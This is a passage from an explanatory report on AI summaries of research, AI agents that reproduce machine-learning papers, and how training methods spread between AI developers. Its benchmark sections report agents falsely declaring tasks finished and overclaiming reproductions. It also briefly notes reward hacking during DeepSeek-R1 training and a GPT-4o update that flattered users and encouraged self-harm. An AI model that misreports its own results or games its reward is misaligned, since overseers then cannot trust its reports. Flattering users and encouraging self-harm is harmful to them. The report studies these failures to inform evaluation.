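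Tailoring also reduced accuracy. Chan and colleagues used passages from the medical literature to check the explanations that models added. When GPT-5.2 received a profile of the reader, the share of its explanations that passed fell from 64% to 51%. Each check used only five retrieved passages, so some of the explanations that failed may have been true but not covered by those passages. Even so, an explanation that suits the reader better may be less reliable, and the reader will not be able to tell from their impression of it.

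### Summaries that claim too much

A reader who understands a summary can still be misled if the summary is wrong. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They called a conclusion generalized if it left out a quantity, stated a result in the present tense or recommended an action. For example, "The drug helped 60% of the patients in the trial" might become "The drug helps patients".

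Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalized conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarized the 100 abstracts, 65 of its summaries contained one, and 80 did when the researchers told it to avoid inaccuracies. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions, whereas summaries from three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, so progress alone may not have solved the problem since the last tests in March 2025.

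The researchers also compared AI summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical digest. The odds of a generalized conclusion (the number of summaries with one divided by the number without) were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, greatly reduced the problem in summaries of abstracts. But people who use a chatbot through its website usually can't change that setting.

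Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the broader claims were false. Some may have been justified by other evidence, and scientists often write this way too. For *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators compared 223 AI-written statements about the contributions of 50 machine-learning papers with the papers themselves. They judged 91.7% fully supported and none entirely unsupported, a more reassuring result. The results probably differ partly because machine-learning papers routinely use the present tense for their findings, and partly because the annotators checked whether the papers supported each statement, not whether the tense had changed.

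Claims that AI summaries beat human ones also call for caution. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), these claims rest partly on ratings by other language models, which may favour text like their own. Comparisons also penalise human writers for adding facts not in the source, although people more often add them deliberately to give context, while models more often make them up.

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people short research conclusions in different wordings and collected 100 responses from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek. Laypeople judged statements such as "statins reduce the risk" of heart problems to be more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did. The models' ratings were higher still. So the people who rely most on summaries may be the least likely to discount an exaggerated one. Someone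 without training who reads that a technique "makes models safe" may not suspect that it was tested on only two small models.

### Whether people can explain what they learned

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) comes closer to testing whether people can explain something. In seven experiments with 10,462 participants, people learned about a topic from either AI-written summaries or web links, then wrote advice on it. Those who used the summaries reported shallower knowledge and felt less invested in their advice. Their advice had less substance and fewer original ideas, and recipients were less likely to adopt it. Adding live web links to the summaries did not remove the difference in reported depth of knowledge.

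The researchers attribute the effect to the work that a summary spares the reader, so they predicted it even where both groups received the same core facts. Yun told his university, NMSU in New Mexico, that ordinary search makes people pose queries, compare sources and put the results together. This seems plausible, but thin advice doesn't prove that the writer understood little, because a person who feels less invested may write down less of what they know.

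*Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, did not find the effect. It assigned 194 people to a search engine or a chatbot that used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. Participants researched one of four debated questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, listed arguments before and afterwards, and explained their own position. The researchers expected chatbot users to list fewer new arguments and reason less critically, but found no significant difference in either.

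This is weak evidence against Melumad and Yun. With about 97 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. It also measured something different, and the researchers changed how they counted arguments after seeing that most people did not repeat the ones they had listed at the start. The topics matter too, because most people can argue about school uniforms from experience, but almost nobody can do that about activation patching.

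Other results are mixed. *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025) reports that students who knew little about a topic gave more accurate answers on average after using a language model than after using search. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT felt more engaged but did worse on a test than students who studied in the traditional way.

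In education more broadly, the average effect of AI tools is favourable. *The calculator analogy* reviews four large meta-analyses from 2025, which combine the results of many studies, and all four link language models to better knowledge and reasoning. But the effects can vary widely around such averages. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 trials of personalised learning aids with 955 participants and found an average gain of 0.53 standard deviations. Its prediction interval, the range in which the effect of a new trial would probably fall, ran from −0.81 to 1.88. How people use these tools may matter more than whether they use them, because a tool that makes a student work through a proof and one that gives the answer could both count as learning aids.

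### Judging whether a result is true

AI tools are currently least dependable when helping readers decide whether to believe a paper. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on abstracts from 30 cancer trials. None of the trials had found a significant benefit on its main measure, but the abstracts made the treatments sound better than the results justified. Each abstract also had a neutral version. In one pair, the slanted version called a treatment "at least as effective" as the alternative, while the neutral one called it "not more effective".

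The models rated how likely each treatment was to help patients, from 0 to 10. In an earlier study, medical experts had rated treatments 0.71 points higher on average after reading the slanted abstracts, and the slant had a larger effect on all 22 models. The effect remained when the models rewrote the abstracts for ten-year-olds. Three models scored these rewrites, and they rated treatments 2.47 to 4.32 points higher when the original abstract was slanted. No people rated the rewrites, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would mislead a human reader.

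When asked directly about the slant, the same models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. Yun and colleagues also found that suitable instructions could reduce the effect on a model's ratings. A reader who already suspects exaggeration can therefore get useful help, but a novice is less likely to ask for it.

AI models have a similar weakness when they check a claim against a paper. *Sci2Pol* (2025) found that leading models often accepted overstated or only partly supported claims as fully supported, because they missed qualifications in the source. A person who uses one model to check another's summary may therefore be falsely reassured.

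Expert readers have trouble too. Akpinar and colleagues showed 69 people with machine-learning experience three versions of AI paper abstracts: the original, one edited by a model, and one written by a model from the full paper. The readers could not reliably tell them apart, and they rated the edited versions highest for clarity and trustworthiness. Because the ratings measure only how the abstracts came across, a model can make research seem more trustworthy by editing the abstract, even though the research stays the same.

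Difficulty judging which methods work limits harmful uses of research as well as good ones. Someone who wants to weaken a model's safeguards gains little from a summary of a method that doesn't work, and may not be able to tell from reading alone which methods do. They could find out by testing the methods, and AI agents that carry out a paper's experiments may make that easier.

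## From reading a paper to making it work

To test a published method, a reader has to get it running, and the paper alone often doesn't contain enough information to do that. Researchers call this reproduction, which means obtaining results consistent with the published ones. The work ranges from rerunning code that the original researchers released to rebuilding the whole method from the text.

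### What a paper leaves out

When a paper omits its settings, readers have to guess them. Coakley and colleagues used a language model to check 52,328 experimental papers for seven things that help others repeat the work: code, public data, the split between training and test data, an outline of the algorithm, the hardware, the software versions and the experiment's settings. The share of papers covering at least five of the seven rose from 8% in 2014 to 43% in 2024. Only 1.7% covered all seven, although not every paper needs them all.

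Papers also often omit the amount of computing needed. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference as a test for AI agents, and could take the computing requirement directly from only 20 of them. For seven papers, a file released with the model gave a different setting from the one in the paper.

Other gaps come from tacit knowledge, which in AI research includes conventions so familiar to specialists that they don't write them down. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a paper that refers to a "standard" way of altering the training data that exists only in another group's code. Programming libraries also fill in any setting the user leaves blank, so two people who follow the same paper with different libraries can run different experiments without knowing it.

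Much of this knowledge is easier to recover than a laboratory technician's feel for a cell culture, because it is written down somewhere, usually in code. Judgement is harder to find in writing. An experienced researcher may notice that a result looks too good, or that a training run has gone wrong and isn't worth finishing.

Even highly rated papers have gaps. For *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) chose 20 papers that the ICML conference had selected for special presentation. They still compiled notes from the original researchers for every paper, partly to clarify it and partly to rule some experiments out of scope.

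A patient expert can reproduce many papers without using the original code. Edward Raff tried this with 255 papers and succeeded with 162, or 64%, as he describes in The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*. But he knew the field well, and few people could put in that much work.

### How often researchers share code and data

Released code removes much of the guesswork, and researchers now release it far more often. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of papers with both code and public data rose to 64%. Most of that rise came from code sharing, which went from 13% of papers in 2014 to 69% in 2024, while the use of public data rose from 68% to 91%. The share of papers with neither fell from 29% to 4%.

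Four of the five conferences introduced reproducibility checklists, starting with NeurIPS in 2019. Code sharing was already rising by about 4 percentage points a year before then, and rose by about 6 a year afterwards, so Coakley and colleagues credit a broader movement towards openness. The yearly increase in hardware reporting jumped from about half a point to 7.6 points. The checklists may have helped most with dull details that researchers would otherwise have skipped.

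Salunkhe and colleagues found that 33% of the 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers that a program could fully classify had released code, data and weights. Another 44% had released code but no weights, and 13% had released no code. About 77% had therefore shared code, but this figure covers only one conference. Salunkhe and colleagues also cite a figure of 19.5% for three conferences in 2024, but that count included only papers with a GitHub link in the abstract.

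Sharing code does not guarantee that it works. Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, but they did not rerun any experiments. They took success rates from an earlier replication study, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), and applied them to each year's papers:

estimated share = 0.86 × (papers with code and data) + 0.33 × (papers with data only)

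For 2024 this gives 0.86 × 0.64 + 0.33 × 0.27, or about 0.64. But the rates come from very few papers. The 86% is six successes out of seven, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 97%, and the 33% is five out of fifteen. The replication study also mentions another team that had code and data for eight language-processing papers and reproduced only 25%. The 64% is therefore a rough guess, although the growth in sharing is well established.

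### How a reproduction agent works

A reproduction agent is an AI system that turns a paper into working code and reruns its experiments. Hu and colleagues describe their agent, ReproAgent, in enough detail to imagine how it would try to reproduce the Muon optimizer.

ReproAgent splits the paper into sections, and a language model extracts every passage that requires code, such as a step of the algorithm, a training setting or a way of measuring the result. For Muon, one requirement would be to repeat the update of the matrix M ten times. The agent records where each requirement came from and which part of the program should meet it. Without this record, agents tend to lose details during a long job. They may replace the paper's algorithm with a generic training procedure, and the program will still run and produce plausible numbers.

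Next, the agent looks for details the paper doesn't state. It searches the published code of related projects and attaches useful pieces to the requirements they help with. For Muon, it might find that Jordan and Moonshot scale the updates differently. If it picks the wrong scaling, the code will still run, but the results may not match the paper's.

The agent then plans the files and writes them one at a time. For each file, the language model receives only the relevant requirements, borrowed code and finished files.

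Old software and unfamiliar hardware cause problems when the agent tries to run the program. In the tests by Salunkhe and colleagues, some software packages had no ready-made version for the processors in their computers. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, failed on five papers for this reason. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had similar problems, and on one paper it rebuilt the missing package from its source code. On another, it substituted a version it had not checked, and the grader disqualified the attempt.

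ReproAgent also checks the code against the list of requirements and marks each requirement as met, missing, in the wrong place or inconsistent with the paper. This can catch a program that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. ReproAgent then repairs only the affected files, for up to five rounds across the whole program.

Finally, an agent has to compare its results with the paper's claims. One paper in the RECLAIM collection reports 79.42% accuracy on a set of images, and an agent succeeds only if its experiment comes close enough to that number. The most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 attempts, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 38 attempts the agent measured the wrong released file, and in nine it repeated a number that came with the original researchers' files.

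### How a failed claim can earn a high score

Starace and colleagues grade a reproduction with a rubric, a long list of requirements that they wrote with one of each paper's original researchers. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements. Some concern whether the code is right, some whether the experiments ran and some whether the results match. Each requirement scores 1 or 0, and the scores combine into a weighted average:

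S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here s is the score for one part of the rubric and w is its importance. Suppose that an agent tries to reproduce a paper whose central claim is that Muon needs less computing than AdamW. With invented weights and scores, the grading could look like this:

| Part of the rubric | Weight | Requirements met | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code implements both methods correctly | 5 | 9 of 10 | 4.5 |
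| The experiments run to the end | 2 | 2 of 2 | 2.0 |
| The results match the paper | 3 | 1 of 3 | 1.0 |
| Total | 10 | | 7.5 |

The reproduction scores 75%, but its only result that matches the paper is the final error of the AdamW run. The agent failed to show the paper's central claim, that Muon saves computing, on either a small model or a larger one. Giving credit for partial progress makes the score useful for comparing agents, but a reader who saw only the 75% might conclude that the agent had confirmed the paper.

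Salunkhe and colleagues avoid this by choosing one result for each paper in advance. Their grader, a language model, scores each attempt from 0 to 10, and only a score of 8 or more counts as a reproduction. On papers that came with code but no weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored at least 6, a partial result, on 22 of 33 papers but reproduced only 9.

A failed match does not show that the paper is wrong either. In the Muon example, the agent might have chosen a poor update size, tuned AdamW better than the original researchers did, or had bad luck with the random starting weights. In 76 of the 400 RECLAIM attempts, the agent ran the experiment faithfully and still missed the target. Nobody repeated those experiments by hand, so the researchers could not tell whether the agent's errors, chance or differences in hardware were to blame.

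### How well agents do

In PaperBench, agents received the paper and the clarifications but could not use the original code. They had up to 12 hours and one modest graphics chip, and the researchers then reran each finished program on a clean machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 21.0%, followed by OpenAI's o1 at 13.2%. Most of the models stopped early, often wrongly declaring the work finished. When Starace and colleagues prevented this and changed the instructions, o1's score rose to 24.4%, and to 26.0% with 36 hours.

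Eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning also attempted the task. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first because it wrote code quickly, but it made little progress after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The sample is small, and taking the best of three attempts favours the humans. Still, even these well-qualified people completed less than half of the weighted requirements.

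These scores date from early 2025, and newer systems do much better on at least part of the task. PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the benchmark, grades only whether the code looks right, not the results it produces. o1 scored 43.4% on this version, while ReproAgent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 73.7% in 2026. DeepCode, a rival system, scored 73.5%, but with one run per paper that gap is too small to be meaningful. A high Code-Dev score also doesn't guarantee a working reproduction, since o1's scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated (0.48).

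RECLAIM gives agents a paper and whatever its researchers released. The best success rate was 41% for papers with code, data and weights, 27% for those without weights and 15% for those without code. But Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so stronger models might well beat these rates.

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier step, getting released code to run on a blank machine. Its 51 tasks come from AI, computer systems and other sciences. A hidden test runs a small version of one experiment, in one case with 64 training examples and three training steps, so a pass shows that the software works, not that the paper's result holds. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 51.0% of the tasks, and the weakest of the five models passed 7.8%. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped on its own, often after checking something easier than the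 task required, or something different.

| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | What the score measures | Human result | Best reported agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Paper and clarifications | Weighted share of all requirements | 41.4% on three papers | 26.0% |
| PaperBench Code-Dev | Paper and clarifications | Weighted share of code requirements | None | 73.7% |
| RECLAIM | Paper and everything released with it | Papers whose chosen result the agent matched | None | 41%, 27% or 15%, depending on what researchers released |
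| DeployBench | Paper, code and a blank machine | Tasks in which a small experiment ran | None | 51.0% |

Agents do better when the released code is already known to work. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, recent models have nearly reached the maximum score on CORE-Bench, a test that includes only papers whose code reproduces their results.

The newest system cards don't include updated PaperBench results. OpenAI included PaperBench in the GPT-5.2 card in December 2025 but introduced a different set of research tests with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the new set, which leaves out PaperBench. In the test closest to it, models must find bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments. The 41 bugs had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and Astra scored 78.05%. This suggests that frontier models are now good at a major part of reproduction,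 though finding a bug in existing code is easier than rebuilding a method from a paper.

LLM Stats' *PaperBench Leaderboard* lists a higher score, 63.5% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, without giving the benchmark version. It is more likely a Code-Dev score, because it is within the range of other systems' scores on that version and far above any result on the full benchmark.

In the largest trial, which took place outside a benchmark, Hugging Face and the website AlphaXiv invited people in the summer of 2026 to reproduce that year's ICML papers with coding agents. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, but only 266 (12%) were fully reproduced. Many other attempts were inconclusive because material was missing or the agents had tested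 the method only on a small scale.

### Which barriers fall and which remain

Agents have made the programming much cheaper. The RECLAIM attempts cost an average of $12.21 each, or $66 for every confirmed reproduction. Agents can also help explain why a paper doesn't reproduce. *ReproRepo* (2026) compared their findings with problems that people had reported on GitHub. Without running any code, the best agent raised at least one related problem for about 90% of the papers, although agents were less reliable at finding a problem's exact location.

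The original code still seems to make a large difference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 41% of the papers with code, data and weights but only 12% of those without code. Some of that gap may have other causes, because Salunkhe and colleagues compared different papers instead of testing the same papers with and without their code. Reproducing a paper with released weights also often requires only testing the finished model. Still, the result suggests that withholding code makes reproduction harder, at least for agents of this strength.

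The cost of computing is harder to assess. It did not limit the agents in RECLAIM, since they used only about 18% of the computing they were allowed. They made 48 attempts at the 12 most demanding papers, used 6% of the allowance and succeeded once. But the researchers had chosen the cheapest experiment that supported each paper's claim, and none needed more than 96 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. At their price of $2 an hour, 96 hours costs $192. Training a leading model costs far more, and an agent that writes the training program perfectly does not reduce that cost.

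Smaller experiments can still be too expensive for individuals. Hugging Face offered 750 grants of computing credit for the ICML challenge, and participants had claimed them all by 17 July. An agent can save some computing by finding a more efficient training method. In one test in the Astra system card, models try to speed up the training of a small language model on a single chip. The test resembles the contest that produced Muon. Astra did better than its predecessor, but OpenAI warns that the test does not show that a model can run training at frontier scale.

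Agents are also poor judges of their own success. In RECLAIM they claimed 128 reproductions, but the grader confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed too few, with 19 claimed and 27 confirmed. The grader can be wrong too, though its scores matched people's scores of the same attempts fairly well. In the ICML challenge, teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some refutations turned out to be wrong when people checked them. The challenge also uncovered real errors, including a flawed theorem, and several of the original researchers confirmed the findings. Abid concludes that agents can help with the growing volume of papers but that people still have to oversee them.

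These benchmarks all use ordinary research papers, mostly on machine learning, so a 41% success rate is not the chance that someone could turn a dangerous paper into a working attack. An attacker might not have to meet the benchmarks' standard, because a method can be useful without matching the published number. But a closed model might refuse to help, and its developer might notice the attempt. These protections are weaker with open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

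## How published methods spread from one developer to others

A company that wants to match a rival's model can learn from more than the rival's papers. It can download the weights if the rival has released them, train its own model on the rival's outputs, or hire the rival's staff. It may also find the same method independently. Sometimes news of a success is enough, because other companies then know that the attempt is worth the money. Withholding a paper blocks only one of these channels, so its effect depends on how much knowledge spreads through the others.

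### How other developers caught up with GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. It kept the weights private and sold access through an API. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier finished in 2022, traces what other developers did next. Cottier used public sources and consulted about 30 experts, but many of his figures are rough estimates. His ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

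By December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, Google's sister company DeepMind had a better model called Gopher, although it did not publish a paper about it for another year. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 came in May 2022, when Meta released OPT-175B. Its average accuracy on 14 benchmarks was about 2% lower than GPT-3's, just close enough for Cottier to count the two as equally good.

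Money was the main obstacle. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3 (with a range of $15–130 million), including $12 million for the final training run. Meta spent about $6 million in total, including $1.7 million for its final run. Part of the drop in cost came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient, and Meta could also draw on more public software and research. Even so, Cottier is 85% confident that in those two years, the only developers of publicly known models of this kind were companies with more than $10 million in capital or partnerships that included such a company.

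OpenAI's paper described GPT-3's design, training process and settings. Cottier estimates that knowing all the settings saves about 8% (range 1–20%) of the computing needed to copy such a model. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, saved about a month by using GPT-3's settings for a smaller model. But the lack of good public training code delayed it by about two months, and the lack of a large enough dataset by another month. Meta had more people and money, and the missing code delayed it by only about two weeks. The published details saved EleutherAI some time, but it lacked the chips to match GPT-3 and had still not done so when Cottier wrote.

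For the richest developers, the news of GPT-3's success seems to have mattered more than the details. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, but Cottier thinks they hadn't realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably models improve as they get bigger. The paper contained both the news and the method, so their effects are hard to separate. But OpenAI could have withheld every setting and still revealed the most valuable lesson by showing what the model could do.

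Without the GPT-3 paper and related work on scale, another developer would probably have learnt that lesson independently soon afterwards. Cottier estimates a delay of about six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

Papers had helped a few companies build models similar to GPT-3, and released weights then let many more people use one. Cottier counted nine other models similar to GPT-3 that came before OPT-175B, and none had widely accessible weights. Meta gave OPT-175B to researchers who applied for it, and soon afterwards the international project BigScience let anyone download a similar model, BLOOM. Cottier thinks that hundreds to thousands of people then had the skill and resources to run such a model themselves. Generating 150 million words with BLOOM took about a day and $240 of computing, while the same amount of text from GPT-3 would have cost about $4,000 through OpenAI's API.

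Cottier's study provides little evidence about the remaining channels. He did not examine training on another model's outputs, and left out leaks and espionage because he saw no sign that they had mattered. Hiring may have been important, since he estimates that a core team needed at least two years of combined experience with large models. Former OpenAI researchers who had worked on GPT-3 took such experience with them when they founded Anthropic in 2021.

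### How reasoning training spread after DeepSeek-R1

A reasoning model works through a problem in a long series of written steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, and published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and a program rewards the good ones. DeepSeek started with a language model it had already built, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming whose answers a computer can check. For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers. A simple rule gave each answer a reward *r* for being correct and in the right format, and the training program then compared the answers with one another:

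Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and, leaving format aside, each correct answer earns 1 and each wrong one earns 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets A = −0.58. The program makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones and less likely to write answers like the wrong ones, but limits how much each step can change the model. An older method used a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the rewards. Comparing the answers with one another removes the need for that second model, which saves a lot of computing.

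A first version, R1-Zero, learnt this way without seeing any human examples of reasoning. During training, its accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its output mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added more training stages to make R1. Guo and colleagues warn other developers that when a neural network, rather than a fixed rule, scored the answers, the model tended to find ways to get high scores without doing the task well.

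DeepSeek did not publish its training data. According to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*, the first version of the report also omitted cost and hardware figures. In September 2025, a peer-reviewed version in the journal *Nature* included the company's figures, which showed that it had spent $294,000 and used 512 Nvidia H800 chips. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says the base model had cost about another $6 million. But DeepSeek had released the base model's weights too, so another developer could start from them and avoid most of that expense.

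The published method influenced other researchers. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025 up to September. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested that it worked. These are informed opinions, and nobody seems to have counted how many developers changed their plans because of the report.

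DeepSeek also spread the ability by using R1's outputs to train smaller models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME problems, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Training on R1's outputs took about 4 billion tokens of text, compared with the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for the base model. A developer could therefore get much of R1's skill at mathematics without running the reinforcement learning, as long as the new model wasn't too small.

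DeepSeek may have benefited in the same way. In January 2025, media reported that OpenAI researchers suspected it of training R1 on their models' outputs. DeepSeek told the *Nature* reviewers that R1 had not learnt from reasoning examples written by OpenAI models, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages used for the base model contained many answers from OpenAI models. Tunstall could not be completely sure the denial was true, but he thought the replications showed that the recipe worked without OpenAI's examples. Later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens this way.

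It is harder to tell how much came from the report and how much from the news about o1. Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1, and some may have started before they could read DeepSeek's report. But their discoveries were not fully independent, because they all knew that OpenAI had succeeded. Epoch AI gives another example of how useful such news can be. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with little public information about how it worked.

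Staff moves are the least visible way that methods spread between developers. The revised R1 report marks at least five contributors as having left DeepSeek, but doesn't list where they went. Epoch AI notes that researchers often move from richer developers to poorer ones, and also in the other direction.

### How far open-weight models are behind

The lag between closed and open-weight models measures how quickly capabilities become available to everyone, whatever the channel. Epoch AI estimates that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open model available and counted the time since the most recent date on which no closed model was clearly better.

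Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, which is a generous rule. If the open model has to score higher than the closed one, the average lag grows to six months. Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0), then eight months old, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), then five months old.

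The lag is longer for computer security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The cyber index is more relevant to misuse than the general index, which doesn't measure dangerous abilities separately. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. But good results on general benchmarks don't show that Amodei was wrong about cyber capabilities.

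The true gaps may well be larger. Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public tests. The index also leaves out models that companies keep to themselves. The newsletter Interconnects AI raises similar doubts about another composite index, but predicts that open models will stay close in coding, where public data is plentiful and a computer can check the answers. A benchmark score also doesn't show that a model is useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's models so profitable.

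These lags also describe only the past. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that the time since closed models reached a given level is different from the time open models will need to reach today's best. A four-month lag therefore does not mean that any new capability will be freely available in four months.

### Whether publication explains the short lag

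Falling scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index suggest that the leaders have been publishing less, which would weaken the case that a short lag comes from followers copying published work. Epoch AI estimated the lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in 2026. The slight increase fits the idea that secrecy slows the followers down, but it may not mean much, because the first estimate averages over nearly three years and the second over only five months. Followers can also keep using older papers long after the leaders stop publishing new ones.

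The timing raises another doubt. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes about three months. If so, a four-month lag leaves only about a month to read a paper, test the method and fix what goes wrong. Some followers must be starting before the leader has released anything, or getting the knowledge elsewhere.

Epoch AI thinks computing power explains more. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (which makes the GLM models) combined. The author's weak guess is that the overall gap in computing has stayed roughly constant, and that this has kept the gap in capabilities roughly constant too. Copying methods favours the followers less than one might expect, because the leaders can also read open developers' reports. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not spared them the cost of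 research.

Training on a better model's outputs favours the followers, since the leaders have no better model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that it cuts the computing a follower needs by several times, though probably not tenfold. The evidence is limited, and the savings vary greatly between benchmarks. Followers still need their own reinforcement learning to get reasoning that works on a wide range of tasks.

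The lag also depends on business decisions. Meta released the weights of its Llama models but not those of Muse Spark, which came out in April 2026 and scored 155.1 on the ECI, 3.5 points more than Kimi K2.6. If Meta had released Muse Spark's weights, the gap between open and closed models would have shrunk without any knowledge moving from one developer to another.

Publication still matters. Much of it now comes from the followers, who learn from one another. DeepSeek, for example, used the Muon optimizer after Moonshot had made it work on large models. Open reports may help the followers keep pace even as the leaders disclose less.

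The most direct evidence for separating the channels would be dated internal company records showing when a team began work on a method and what prompted it. Cottier tried to reconstruct this for GPT-3 through interviews, and his wide range for independent discovery, one to 18 months, shows how difficult it is from outside. Researchers could also compare many advances, some published in full and others kept secret, and measure how long rivals with similar computing power took to match each one. Models that a company never offers to the public would be especially informative, because rivals can't train on their outputs. If rivals matched these models just as quickly, training on outputs would be less important than it seems.

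Researchers could test the methods by training copies of one base model with the same computing budget, using only a published recipe for some and a stronger model's outputs for others. This would show how much each source helps a developer who uses it, but not how often developers use it. To measure that, researchers would need companies' records of suspicious API use and data on where their departing staff go.

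### Who gains from the spread

Supporters of open release argue that it keeps a few companies from controlling a powerful technology and lets outsiders check their claims. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Tunstall likewise argues that without a norm of sharing methods, it becomes very hard to judge whether these systems are dangerous. Open release also has economic benefits. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

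In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite GitHub figures showing nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, 98% more than in 2023, and a surge in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. They acknowledge that few studies directly measure the economic effect of open-weight models. The ability to build such models has spread less widely than the ability to use them because training is expensive.

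The opposing concern is that publication shortens the time in which only a few developers have a dangerous capability. During that time, they can restrict who uses it, watch for misuse and withdraw a faulty model. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after it made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, because people can download the model's weights and keep their own copies. According to Casper and colleagues, people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that if someone gets around R1's safeguards, the model's better reasoning could make a dangerous plan more workable.

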